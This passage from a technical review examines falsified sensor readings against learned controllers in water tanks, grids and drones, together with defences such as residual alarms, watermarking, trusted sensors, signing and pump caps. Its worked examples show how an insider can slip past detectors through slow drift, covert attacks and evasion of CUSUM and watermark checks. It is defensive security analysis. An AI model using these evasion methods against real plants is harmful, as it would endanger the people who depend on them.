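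Experiments with camera images support the objection. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) dropped the limit on the size of the change and required only that each false image look realistic and follow plausibly from the ones before. In a driving simulator, a false image could show a crossing without the pedestrians who were on it. The attacker, who knew the policy and all its defences, defeated every defence tested, including some that had withstood large changes made by earlier attacks, and cut rewards by more than half. Sun and colleagues conclude that the defences had looked strong because earlier attacks, even when allowed large changes, could hardly alter what an image showed.

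The same lesson applies to a controller that takes readings from five sensors instead of images. A false report of an empty road or a half-full tank is a large change to the input, but it is also an ordinary reading.

### Setting ε from the alarms

Defenders of hardening can reply that the alarms still limit an insider who wants to stay hidden, and that hardening can deal with whatever gets past them. For a controller with a smoothness limit, the condition is

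$$L\,\varepsilon_{\text{alarm}} < \Delta ,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{alarm}}$ is the largest falsification that the alarms let through and $\Delta$ is the smallest change in output that causes harm. If the heater does damage at half a kilowatt above its correct power, and $L$ is 5, the alarms must catch any falsification of 0.1 or more. If that would cause too many false alarms, engineers can lower $L$ to 2.5 and let the alarms pass anything below 0.2.

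The battery study partly supports this reply. The most harmful attack more than tripled the house's consumption but was obvious. The attack that was hard to detect did little damage by comparison, adding 0.025 to the figure for the controller with fixed settings.

However, neither that study nor the voltage study set ε this way. Chung and Zhang chose 0.1 to challenge the controller without making the readings unrealistic. If their voltages are on the usual scale, where 1 is nominal, 0.1 is 10 per cent of nominal, twice the deviation the grid allows. A bus at nominal voltage could then appear far outside its limits, and a real control room would probably react.

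Sun and colleagues also show that an alarm may not limit the size of a change at all. An alarm that checks whether readings are plausible will accept a large falsification that is consistent with everything else the operator can see. The permitted set $B(s)$ then includes some distant states and excludes some nearby ones. The 2020 formulation allows this, since $B(s)$ can be any set of states, but the experiments use a simple box around the true reading. A better test of the combined defence would be to train a controller against every reading that a particular plant's alarms would accept.

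### Small errors that last

An insider with months of access can also keep a small error in place, and limiting the error in each action does little to limit the cumulative effect. Suppose the toy tank's controller changes the pump speed by 5 units for every metre of error in the level, and an attacker reports the level 0.10 metres too low. The smoothness limit guarantees only that the pump speed is wrong by at most 0.5 units. A pump running 0.5 units too fast adds 5 centimetres a minute to the level and would overflow the tank in ten minutes.

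That would not happen, because the later readings also rise as the tank fills. If $x$ is how far the true level is above its target, then

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5\,(x_k - 0.10) = 0.5\,x_k + 0.05 .$$

The level rises by 5 centimetres, then 2.5, and settles 10 centimetres above the target, far below the overflow. It never gets further from the target than that, however long the attack lasts and however the attacker varies the error within 0.10 metres.

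Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, prove results of this kind for neural networks. They train the controller together with a second function, $V$, which behaves rather like stored energy. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks that whenever $V(x) \le \rho$, the next state also satisfies $V \le \rho$, for every disturbance up to a fixed size. If this holds, it applies at every step, so a plant that starts inside the region never leaves it. For the tank, $V = x^2$ and $\rho = 0.01$ would work. Their method certified regions up to 78 times larger than an older technique could. The paper deals with disturbances and errors in the plant model, but its equations would also allow a false reading to be treated as a disturbance.

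This is the best defence hardening offers against a patient insider, but it still depends on a limit for the total error. Many alarms limit only how fast a reading can drift. If the tank's detector bases each prediction on the previous reading, with a threshold of 0.03 metres, an attacker can lower the reported level by a further 0.02 metres every minute without triggering it. After five minutes the error reaches the 0.10 metres assumed in the proof. After 25 minutes it reaches 0.50 metres, and the water, which follows the false reading closely, is about to overflow. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) notes that attacks which link one false input to the next have also degraded hardened controllers more than earlier attacks. To choose an ε that holds for weeks, an engineer needs to know how far a falsified reading can drift from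 the true value before another measurement contradicts it.

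## The view that readings should be checked against physics

People who favour physical checks want operators to look for readings that contradict each other or the plant's known behaviour, instead of relying on the learned controller to tolerate false ones. The physical relationships between readings are the same whatever controls the plant, so engineers can build the check without seeing the controller's weights and keep it when a vendor replaces the controller.

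Physical checks can also limit how far a falsified reading can drift, and hardening requires such a limit. Suppose the toy water tank has a second level sensor on a separate cable that the insider can't reach, and an alarm sounds if the two sensors differ by more than 0.03 metres. An insider who lowers the first reading by 0.02 metres a minute sets off the alarm in the second minute. Lowering it more slowly delays the alarm, but apart from sensor noise, the insider can't push the error past 0.03 metres without setting it off. The check fails if the insider can alter both readings by the same amount.

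### False readings that leave the residual unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, gave the general form of this weakness in 2009. A grid's control room collects more meter readings than it has unknown quantities to work out, and uses the surplus to catch bad readings. In the simplified linear model that they studied,

$$z = Hx + e .$$

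Here $x$ lists the unknown quantities, $z$ lists the readings, the matrix $H$ describes how each reading depends on the unknowns, and $e$ is noise. The control room computes the estimate $\hat{x}$ that best fits the readings. The residual, $z - H\hat{x}$, is the difference between the actual readings and those predicted from the estimate. An alarm sounds if the residual's length $\|z - H\hat{x}\|$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

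Suppose an attacker who knows $H$ picks any false shift $c$ and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The result is exactly what the meters would report if the grid were in the state $x + c$ with the same noise. The best fit therefore moves to $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual has length

$$\|z + a - H(\hat{x} + c)\| = \|z - H\hat{x} + (a - Hc)\| = \|z - H\hat{x}\| .$$

The attack doesn't change the alarm statistic, however large $c$ is. A lower threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that accepts the true readings also accepts the false ones.

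For example, three equally accurate thermometers in one pipe measure a single unknown, the water temperature, so $H$ is a column of three ones and the best fit is the average of their readings.

| Attack | Readings | Estimate | Residual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.00 | 0.14 |
| Add 2 to the first | 12.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.67 | 1.76 |
| Add 2 to the first and second | 12.1, 11.9, 10.0 | 11.33 | 1.64 |
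| Add 2 to all three | 12.1, 11.9, 12.0 | 12.00 | 0.14 |

Changing the readings of one or two thermometers raises the residual more than tenfold, but changing all three leaves the residual unchanged and moves the estimate by the full 2 degrees.

When the attacker has changed two thermometers, the alarm sounds, but the operator may still draw the wrong conclusion because the untouched thermometer now differs most from the average. Liu and colleagues describe a standard remedy from early work on bad readings, in which the operator discards the reading with the largest residual and fits the rest again. Here this would discard the only true reading, and the alarm would stop because the two false ones agree on 12.0 degrees. An operator who knows that nobody could have tampered with the third thermometer would discard the other two instead.

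### How many channels the insider needs

An insider who can't reach every meter has to find a shift $c$ that leaves the other meters' readings alone. If $H_T$ contains the rows of $H$ for the meters out of reach, the condition is

$$H_T\, c = 0 .$$

If the trusted meters alone are enough to work out every unknown, the only solution is $c = 0$, so no attack of this kind exists. Otherwise, the insider can falsify whatever those meters leave undetermined. The pipe has only one unknown, so one trusted thermometer is enough. For a tank where both the level and the outflow are unknown, a trusted level sensor doesn't by itself protect the outflow reading.

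Even in a large system, an attacker can succeed by altering only a few meters. In a simulated grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually had to alter only 10 meters to introduce a chosen error into the estimate of one unknown. Each unknown directly affects only the meters nearby, so the attacker can make the false readings consistent with one another without altering the rest.

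The attacker still has to know $H$, which depends on the current layout of the grid. In a longer version of the paper under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that maintenance and equipment failures often change this layout, and that normally only the control centre has it. They add that experienced operators might notice something odd even when no alarm goes off. These are serious obstacles for an outsider, but a control-room engineer works with the current layout every day and knows what the other operators would find odd.

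Measurements of different kinds can also be checked against each other. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to measure how exposed a plant is, gives the example of an electric motor that reports its speed and torque. The motor's speed limits how much torque it can produce. An attacker who falsifies only the speed may report a pair of values that the motor can't reach, and so has to falsify the torque too.

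The review roughly estimates how likely an attack is from the number of extra channels the attacker must take over. On a simulated 14-bus grid, an attacker who had taken over one of the five generators needed two to six more actuators to stay perfectly hidden, depending on the generator. Adding sensors can raise this number, even if the sensors are unprotected. But the number can change sharply when part of the grid disconnects, so a plant that is safe in one configuration may not be safe in another.

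The number of sensors is misleading if they share equipment or staff. If three thermometers report through one site computer, someone who controls that computer can falsify all three readings. A technician who calibrates all three can also shift them together without using the network. A trusted sensor needs a separate route to the detector and, ideally, a different person to maintain it.

### Covert attacks on a moving plant

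The thermometer example concerns a single moment. In a plant that changes over time, a residual detector also checks that each reading follows from earlier readings and commands. An attacker who can alter both commands and readings can defeat the detector with a covert attack, which changes the plant's behavior and subtracts the effect from the readings.

In the toy tank, the pump holds the level at 2.00 metres by running at half speed. The attacker intercepts the command and runs the pump at full speed. The true level rises by 0.05 metres a minute, so the attacker subtracts 0.05 from the first reading, 0.10 from the second, and so on. The learned controller receives 2.00 every minute and keeps commanding half speed. The detector uses the same command and readings, so it predicts 2.00 and its residual stays at zero until the tank overflows after ten minutes.

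The attacker did not need the controller's weights, because the controller received ordinary readings and responded correctly to them. Hardening the controller would have made no difference. The attack did require an accurate model of the pump and tank, and write access to every channel that would have shown the extra water. *An Online Approach to Cyberattack Detection and Localization in Smart Grid* (2021) notes that researchers have proved covert attacks on linear systems undetectable when the attacker has full knowledge of the system and access to all its sensors. It also reports that a standard detector missed a simulated covert attack on a nonlinear model of a power generator.

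The disguise is weaker if the attacker's model is inaccurate. If the attacker thinks the pump adds 0.08 metres a minute at full speed, when it adds 0.10, the attacker subtracts 0.01 metres too little each minute. That error is below the detector's threshold of 0.03, but a detector that adds up small errors could catch it. An insider may already know the pump's true rate, and otherwise can estimate it from recordings, as in the vehicle attacks.

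Coding the signals reduces the number of channels the operator has to protect. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) proposes a scheme that rules out covert attacks if the operator secures one command channel and two sensor channels. That is a modest requirement for a large plant, provided that the insider doesn't maintain those three channels or hold the code.

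### What an alarm prevents without sounding

Because a hidden attacker has to satisfy the alarms, a detector can reduce the damage even if it never catches anyone. Anand and colleagues express the worst remaining damage as an optimization problem:

$$\max_a\; J(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_D(r) \le \tau .$$

The attacker picks the falsification $a$ that does the most damage $J$ while keeping the alarm statistic $f_D$, computed from the residual $r$, below the threshold. An operator who solves this problem learns how much harm an undetected insider could do, and can use that figure to compare alarm settings.

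The pipe example shows the trade-off between hidden damage and false alarms. If each thermometer has a typical error of 0.1 degrees and reports once a minute, a threshold of 0.245 causes a false alarm about every 20 minutes, which no control room would tolerate for long. Raising the threshold to 0.38 cuts this to about one a day. Starting from the readings in the table, an attacker who controls two of the thermometers could shift the estimate unnoticed by 0.16 degrees with the lower threshold and 0.29 degrees with the higher one. Either shift may be harmless in a water pipe, in which case the alarm limits the attacker enough to prevent damage.

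Varying the threshold at random is another option. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests alternating between periods with few false alarms and periods with a tight limit on hidden attacks. The attacker must then stay within the tighter limit all the time or risk detection, unless they are an insider who can read the detector's current settings.

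Many plants add up residuals over time to catch slow attacks. For readings that are too low, one common rule is

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k - r_k - b),$$

where $b$ is an allowance for noise and the alarm sounds when $S$ passes a threshold. Suppose the toy tank's detector uses $b = 0.005$ and a threshold of 0.06. An insider who lowers the reported level by an extra 0.02 metres each minute adds 0.015 to $S$ each time, and reaches the threshold after four minutes.

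The insider can adapt by using nearly all of the 0.06 at the start and then adding only 0.005 a minute, which the allowance cancels. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes the same worst case, in which the attacker holds the running total at its threshold. In the tank, the error would take about 88 minutes to reach half a metre, compared with 25 without the rule. The rule gives the staff an extra hour to notice the drift but doesn't stop it, as a second level sensor would.

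An attack that never triggers an alarm may look strange in a plant where false alarms are routine. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) therefore also considers attackers who briefly exceed the alarm threshold, but only as often as false alarms normally occur. Operators who have learned to ignore occasional alarms would ignore these too.

The protection an alarm gives also depends on whether it measures the part of the plant where the harm happens. Anand and colleagues simulated seven connected reservoirs. The alarm monitored the first, but the operator needed to keep the sixth at the right level. An attack on the water supply pushed the sixth reservoir well off its target while keeping the alarm statistic below its threshold. For some plants, the damage an attack can do without triggering the alarm has no limit. If a plant is unstable without control, for example,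 an attacker may be able to make the operator's estimate of its state wrong by any amount.

These calculations are harder to apply to learned controllers. According to the review, most assume a linear plant and controller, as Teixeira and colleagues did, while much of the work on nonlinear systems leaves out the requirement that the attacker stay hidden. Engineers can still work out which false readings would not set off the alarms, but they then have to calculate the network's response separately.

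### Neural networks as alarms

Writing down the physics of a large plant takes a lot of work, so researchers have trained neural networks to predict its readings instead. The alarm then depends on a network with weaknesses similar to the controller's.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, showed this on data from two water plants built for research in Singapore. In the study, the purification plant had 25 sensors, 26 actuators and two kinds of alarm. The first used a neural network to predict the plant's next state, and went off if the differences between the predicted and reported states added up to too much over time. The second checked 23 fixed rules for how the equipment should behave. One rule required the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the tank level fell to 500 millimetres.

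The simulated insider could alter the data passing between the equipment and its local computers. The insider knew everything about the neural detector, but knew only whether a given set of data passed or failed the rules. The attack used the network's gradient to find small changes that would fool it, then tried combinations of actuator values until the result also satisfied the rules. The attack cut the detectors' accuracy by over 50 per cent on average. Retraining the detectors on such attacks helped mainly against large changes. The fixed rules did block simpler gradient attacks, which is a reason to keep them alongside any neural detector.

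More recent attackers also learn when to act. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) trained one on an industrial test rig that mixes liquids. It made small, well-timed disturbances that wore out equipment and spoiled the product while resembling normal operation. The neural detectors missed more attacks than before even when the attacker knew nothing about them. They missed still more as the attacker learned more about them, until some caught almost nothing. Pasikhani and colleagues did not test detectors that use physical rules, so the result is evidence only against neural detectors.

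If the alarm is itself a neural network, the attacker's knowledge of that network matters, as it did in the water system that Erba and colleagues studied, even if the attacker doesn't need the controller's weights.

### Secret signals in the commands

All these detectors passively check the readings for contradictions. Watermarking adds an active test, in which the controller mixes a small, secret random signal into its commands and checks the readings for its effect. An attacker who replays old recordings doesn't know the new signal and can't reproduce its effect.

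*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) shows how the check works. Let $z_t$ be the reported state, $\bar{u}_t$ the ordinary command and $e_t$ the secret addition. The residual is

$$r_{t+1} = z_{t+1} - A z_t - B(\bar{u}_t + e_t),$$

where $A$ and $B$ describe the plant. True readings contain the effect of $e_t$, which the last term removes, so the residual is unrelated to $e_t$. Replayed readings contain the effect of some older signal. Subtracting $B e_t$ then leaves a trace of the secret signal in the residual, and the controller can detect it by comparing the two over time.

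Suppose the toy tank's controller secretly adds or subtracts 0.1 from the pump speed at random each minute. This should change the level by 0.01 metres, which is too little to recognize in a single noisy reading. The controller therefore multiplies each residual by the secret signal and averages the products. With true readings, the average tends to zero. With replayed readings, it tends to $-0.10 \times 0.1^2 = -0.001$, which is detectable after about twenty minutes if the residual's noise is 0.01 metres. A stronger signal would reveal the replay sooner but would disturb the level more and wear out the pump. The laboratory replay by Teixeira and colleagues lasted only about three minutes, so a watermark would have to work quickly to catch a replay that short.

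Replay attacks are a natural target for watermarking because they are otherwise hard to detect. *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021) notes that the attacker relies on the plant being in a steady state, where old and new readings look alike. The watermark makes old readings differ from new ones in a way only the controller can check.

An insider can defeat a watermark in several ways. The easiest is to read the commands after the controller has added the secret signal. A covert attacker who feeds those commands into a model of the plant gets false readings that contain the right watermark, without having to separate out the secret signal. An insider with access to the computer that generates the signal can copy it directly. An attacker can also add a slow drift to live readings, which leaves the watermark intact because the readings still contain the plant's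 true response.

Where the watermark is added therefore matters. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) describes a version in which the actuator adds the watermark and checks the readings itself, without revealing the watermark to any other part of the system. Someone who can read only the network would see commands without the watermark, but the technician who services the actuator might still have access to the watermark.

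A different kind of watermark changes the readings instead of the commands. Anand and colleagues describe a filter at the sensor that transforms each reading and a matching filter at the controller that reverses the transformation. Normal control doesn't suffer, since the two filters cancel out. If the tank's sensor secretly multiplied each level by 2 and the controller halved it, a covert attacker who subtracted 0.05 metres in between would remove only 0.025 and fail to hide the attack. An attacker could work out a fixed filter over time, so some designs switch between filters, though someone who configures the sensors would still know them.

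Most watermarking theory deals with linear plants. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) explains that engineers can calculate exactly how detectable a replay becomes and how much control performance drops for these plants, but that extending the methods to nonlinear plants isn't straightforward. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) applies watermarking to learned controllers that steer by camera. Its method trains a second network to predict how the images should change after each command, and looks for the secret signal's effect in those changes. This method needs no equations relating commands to pixels, but an insider might try to fool the second network.

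### Pushing the plant to expose false readings

A controller can also choose its test signal to make particular false readings stand out. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, September 2026) combines this method with trusted sensors. The study assumes the attacker has a perfect model of the plant and knows the controller and the alarm's threshold. The defender has some sensors that the attacker can't tamper with and a list of others under suspicion.

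The defender uses the trusted sensors to calculate the full range of states the plant could be in, allowing for noise. Representing this range with zonotopes, which are many-sided shapes, makes the calculation fast. The range of states determines the range of readings each suspect sensor could give if it were not under attack. If a reading falls outside that range, the sensor is under attack. The controller also makes small changes to its commands, chosen to move the range of readings away from those the attacker is expected to send.

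Tian and colleagues simulated a drone with satellite navigation, a laser scanner, a motion sensor and a barometer. The attacker falsified the satellite and laser readings and pulled the drone off its path without triggering the ordinary alarm. The exposure method identified both falsified sensors within its limit of 50 steps, each a tenth of a second long. It caught the satellite readings at step 17 and the laser readings at step 46 in the weaker of two attacks, and at steps 7 and 14 in the stronger one. An attacker who wants more time before being detected therefore has to falsify the readings less.

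The study doesn't include a run without the pushes, so the trusted sensors alone may account for most of the result. The pushes were also large, at up to 2 metres per second squared, about fifteen times the acceleration that the drone's gentle spiral path required. Tian and colleagues don't report how far the pushes moved the drone. A controller for an insulin pump couldn't disturb a patient that much. Tian and colleagues also started the search when the attack began, on the grounds that the detector's output already looked suspicious, but the attack never set off the alarm. A real operator might start much later, and because neither trusted sensor measured horizontal position, the range of positions consistent with their readings would widen in the meantime.

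The simulated attacker doesn't know about the pushes, despite its supposedly perfect knowledge, because it works out the commands from the controller's normal rule. An insider with access to the actual commands could include the pushes' effects in the false readings, as they could with a watermark. The check against the trusted sensors would still apply to that insider, so it is the more dependable half of the method.

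### Choosing which sensors to believe

When an alarm sounds, the operator has to decide which sensors to keep using. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, automate this decision by keeping a running probability that each sensor is under attack. Their program has a map of which sensors are used to estimate which quantities. An alarm about one quantity raises the probability for the sensors that contribute to it, and the program drops a sensor once its probability is high enough.

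Suppose the probability for one sensor starts at 10 per cent, and the detector raises an alert in 70 per cent of steps under attack and 5 per cent otherwise. After one alert, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.61 ,$$

and if a second alert counts as fresh evidence, it rises to about 0.96. After one step without an alert, however, it falls from 10 per cent to about 3. An insider who knows how to avoid alerts therefore makes the program trust the false sensor more.

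Andersson and Dán tested the program on a simulated cart that balances a pole, using a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor. Each run lasted ten seconds, and the attacks added fixed errors to one or more sensors. In 50 runs of each attack, the program let the pole fall much less often than five alternatives did. In the longer attacks, all five alternatives failed every time. Several of them reacted to suspicious readings by relying on predictions from the model, which became less accurate as the attack went on, while the program kept using the sensors it still classed as reliable.

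One version also pushed the cart to test a sensor when the probability that the sensor was under attack was between 50 and 59 per cent. This version did better than the one that only monitored the readings, especially when the attacker had falsified more than one sensor. The pushes work only if the effect of a command depends on the plant's state. In the toy tank, a faster pump raises the water by the same amount at any level, so a sensor that reads 0.10 metres too low shows the same rise as an accurate one. Tian and colleagues could still expose false readings in a linear plant because their attacker calculated the readings from a model that left out the pushes.

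The experiment used errors large enough to trigger alerts rather than attacks designed to avoid them. Andersson and Dán also assume that the attacker can't alter the commands or the program. That assumption fits an attacker who tampers with sensors from outside, but a plant engineer may have access to the site computer and its software. In the most complex test, the attacker falsified every sensor at some point, but only one at a time, so the program always had unfalsified readings to compare.

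### Deciding which readings to check first

Few operators can afford a trusted backup for every sensor. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, propose a way to rank groups of sensors by how easily an attacker could use them unnoticed. Their score, from an October 2026 paper, is the least evidence an attacker must show the detector for each unit of harm:

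$$\Gamma_M = \min_{u^\top b = 1} \|J b\| .$$

Here $M$ is the group of sensors that the attacker controls and $b$ is the change to their readings. The vector $u$ gives the harm from each change, and the matrix $J$ gives the detector's response. A score of zero means the attacker can do harm without causing any response in the detector, at least for small changes.

Suppose a controller uses the average of two level sensors and the detector checks their difference. An attacker who controls both sensors can raise both readings by the same amount, which shifts the average and leaves the difference at zero, so the score is 0. An attacker who controls only one has to raise its reading by 2 centimetres to shift the average by 1 centimetre. This increases the difference by 2 centimetres, so the score is 2. The operator should therefore worry most about equipment that carries both signals.

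Chebolu and colleagues tested the score on recordings from a hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels, using networks and simpler models to assess the condition of four components. One detector did well by the usual measures, catching 82.8 per cent of random changes to single channels and giving false alarms on about 3 per cent of normal cases. Yet for 64.7 per cent of the pairings of a component with a group of one to four channels, an attacker could change the verdict without any immediate effect on the detector. A detector's results on random changes are therefore a poor guide to how well it would catch an insider who chooses the change deliberately.

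This detector compressed the data from 85 numbers to eight, so it could not detect changes in many directions. A version that kept all 85 had no such blind spots. An operator who finds many blind spots may therefore be better off with a more detailed detector than with a long programme of audits.

To test the ranking, the researchers searched for working attacks in 680 new cases and found 94. The table gives the median number of those attacks an auditor would find within a fixed number of checks, for each order of checking.

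| Order of checking | 10 checks | 25 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Closest to setting off the alarm | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Largest effect on the verdict | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Chebolu and colleagues' score | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

The score found attacks sooner than checking in random order did, though random checking found none, probably through bad luck, since about one case in seven contained an attack. Overall, the score did no better than a simpler ranking that leaves out the detector and orders groups of sensors by how strongly they affect the verdict. Unlike that ranking, the score shows which changes the detector misses, and so where another measurement would help.

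Chebolu and colleagues made such a measurement on a second dataset, using a model that predicted crop yields from five sources of data. Six of the 31 possible groups of sources gave an attacker a harmful blind spot. A direct check on fertilizer use reduced this to two, and a further check on the planted area removed them all. These predictions came from fixed records, whereas a controller's actions change its next readings. An auditor of a learned controller would therefore also have to account for how the controlled system responds, because falsifying a reading for a week may do harm even if that reading has little effect on the next command.

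## The view that the pipeline should be secured and the controller limited

Physical checks often depend on arrangements outside the equations, such as running a sensor on its own cable or having a different person maintain it. Some security engineers think operators should start with these arrangements. They see falsified readings as a problem of who can write to the data pipeline and how much harm the learned controller can do when it is wrong. Neither depends much on how the network works, so restricting access and limiting harm should also help against attack methods that nobody has published yet.

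Recent attacks on ordinary control systems support these priorities. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been connected to the internet, had default passwords or none, and were on the same network as unrelated systems. Attackers don't need machine learning to get into such devices. But an insider already has a password, so defences are also needed after login.

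### From the sensor to the controller

In the toy water tank, the level sensor converts water pressure into metres with a scale factor entered by a technician. Anyone who can change this factor can falsify every reading before it enters the network. A second person can catch this by checking the sensor against a measuring rod after each calibration.

The sensor should then sign the reading. Let $m$ be the message "level sensor 1, 14:05, 2.00 metres". The sensor uses a secret key $d$ to compute a signature $s$, and the central computer checks it with a matching public key $e$:

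$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_d(m), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}_e(m, s) = \text{valid or invalid}.$$

If someone on the network changes a reading from 2.00 to 1.80, the check fails. The check also exposes a replayed message, because yesterday's message contains yesterday's time. Some schemes that need less computation use one shared secret key at both ends, but then an administrator of the central computer can forge readings as well as check them.

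Most control networks have no such protection, according to CISA's guidance *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), which covers the computers that run physical processes. "Zero trust" means that a system doesn't trust an account or device merely because it is inside the network. The guidance prioritizes signing messages over encrypting them, which would hide their contents. Encryption can slow a time-critical system, and messages that are signed but not encrypted are still readable after a certificate expires, so the plant need not stop.

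The site computer is the next place where an insider could change the number. If this computer signs on behalf of all the sensors, its administrator can falsify all their readings, so each sensor needs its own key. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for brain-computer interfaces, describes two ways to provide one. The manufacturer can install a unique credential in each device, or the device can derive its key from tiny physical differences between chips, so that nobody has to record the key. The review also recommends that devices accept only signed firmware, the built-in software that an insider might otherwise replace.

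If a plant has two level sensors, a different person should manage each sensor's key. An insider who manages one key then needs a colleague's help to make both sensors report the same false level.

### Records, software and people who leave

The reading also goes to the historian, where an insider might rewrite it before engineers use it for training. If the historian stores each signature with its reading, a reading that is changed later will fail the check. This would expose the attack by Digge and colleagues, which rewrites recorded states, but not the one by Tsuboi and colleagues if the attacker altered the readings before the sensor signed them.

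Signatures don't reveal whether somebody has deleted a whole entry. A log can show this by linking each entry $m_k$ to the one before:

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, m_k).$$

$H$ is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code and makes it impractical to find different data with the same code. If an administrator alters or deletes entry 500, every later code changes. The administrator could recalculate them all, so a copy of the latest code has to be stored where the administrator cannot change it. CISA advises sending logs out of the control network over a link that allows no control in the other direction. The system at Maroochy kept no traffic log, and even an ordinary one would have helped.

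Changes to the controller itself need approval from more than one person. In the process CISA describes, engineering, safety, operations and maintenance reviewers each examine a proposed change before a manager authorizes it, and staff back up the whole system before and after. A reviewer can easily spot an alarm threshold raised from 0.03 to 0.30 metres, but nobody can tell whether a new set of weights is safe by reading the insulin controller's 6,351 weights and biases. Approval of new weights therefore has to rest on tests, which should be run by someone other than the person who trained the network.

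Former staff are a security risk because control room operators often share accounts. If six operators share a password and one leaves, the other five need a new one. CISA suggests a password vault that changes shared passwords regularly, and temporary access that expires when a maintenance job ends.

Collecting a work laptop isn't enough to shut out someone who has remote access from a second one, so the plant has to close the account at its own end. Control Global, a trade publication, describes a case at Discovery Bay, California, in which a technician whose employer ran the town's water treatment plant was indicted. He was allowed to use remote-access software on his work laptop but allegedly also installed it on his own laptop. According to this account, he used it in January 2021 to remove the plant's main control software. Staff discovered the problem the next day, and nobody reported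 any failures or illness.

Connected vehicles need a different procedure, since a traffic authority can't interview every driver. It can revoke a vehicle's credential so that junctions ignore reports signed with it. The authority must first notice the false report, for example by comparing the reported queue with a camera's count, and then get the revocation to every junction. Vehicles may also carry many short-lived certificates to protect their drivers' privacy, so revoking only one would achieve little. If an attacker at the Cologne junction used twenty stolen identities to invent twenty cars, the authority would have to find most of those identities to restore normal waits.

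A device with a valid key can still sign a false value, so signing doesn't guarantee a true reading. It does narrow the search for the source of an error, because the operator knows the error arose at or before the device that holds the key.

### Caps on each action and on their total

If a false reading gets through, limits on the controller can still reduce the harm. Without limits, the toy tank overflows after the pump runs at full speed for ten minutes.

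Suppose the engineers limit changes in pump speed to 0.1 a minute. If an attacker then reports a low level, the pump runs at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 over the first five minutes. The actual level rises by 0.15 metres in that time and by 0.05 metres a minute afterwards. The rate limit alone therefore delays the overflow by only two minutes, from ten minutes to 12.

A cap on the speed itself works better. With a cap of 0.6, the level can rise by at most

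$$0.10 \times 0.6 - 0.05 = 0.01 \text{ metres a minute}.$$

With the cap in place, no single action can do much harm. But a patient attacker can still make the tank overflow after 50 minutes by keeping the pump at or just below the cap, as the attackers in ReLUSyn did with the artificial pancreas's upper limit.

The engineers therefore also need a limit on the total. A counter $S$ can add up how far each command $u_k$ exceeds half speed, the setting that normally keeps the level steady:

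$$S_{k+1} = S_k + (u_k - 0.5), \qquad S \le 3 .$$

Each unit of $S$ stands for 0.10 metres of extra water, so the limit allows a rise of 0.30 metres. An attacker who holds the pump at 0.6 reaches the limit after 30 minutes, when the tank is at 2.30 metres. The limiter then allows the pump no more than half speed. It uses only the commands, so false level readings don't affect it.

The counter can still rely on a wrong estimate of the town's water use. If people use slightly less than the engineers assumed, so that demand lowers the level by 0.049 metres a minute instead of 0.05, the tank gains a millimetre a minute even with the pump at half speed. It would overflow 200 minutes later. The counter lengthens the emergency from ten minutes to nearly four hours, and somebody has to look at the tank in that time.

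Caps also limit the controller when its inputs are genuine. If the town's use doubles in the morning, a pump capped at 0.6 can't keep up, and the level falls by 0.04 metres a minute. The engineers could raise the cap at breakfast time, but an insider who knows the schedule would attack then.

Where the limit is implemented matters as much as its value. If it is a setting in the learned controller's software, whoever administers the software can raise it. A float switch that cuts the pump's power when the water gets too high has no connection to the network, so an attacker would have to go to the tank to defeat it.

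### When to hand control to a fallback

A fallback controller takes over before the plant reaches a dangerous state. Engineers call the usual design Simplex. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, it pairs a capable controller that nobody has verified with a simple backup that engineers can verify, and a monitor switches to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe region. In the toy tank, the backup only needs to stop the pump. The rule could work like this:

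1. Every minute, the monitor receives the water level.
2. If the level is below 2.35 metres, the monitor passes the learned controller's command to the pump.
3. If it is 2.35 or higher, the monitor discards the command and the fallback stops the pump.
4. The fallback stays in control until the level has dropped to 2.10, so that the two controllers don't alternate every few minutes.

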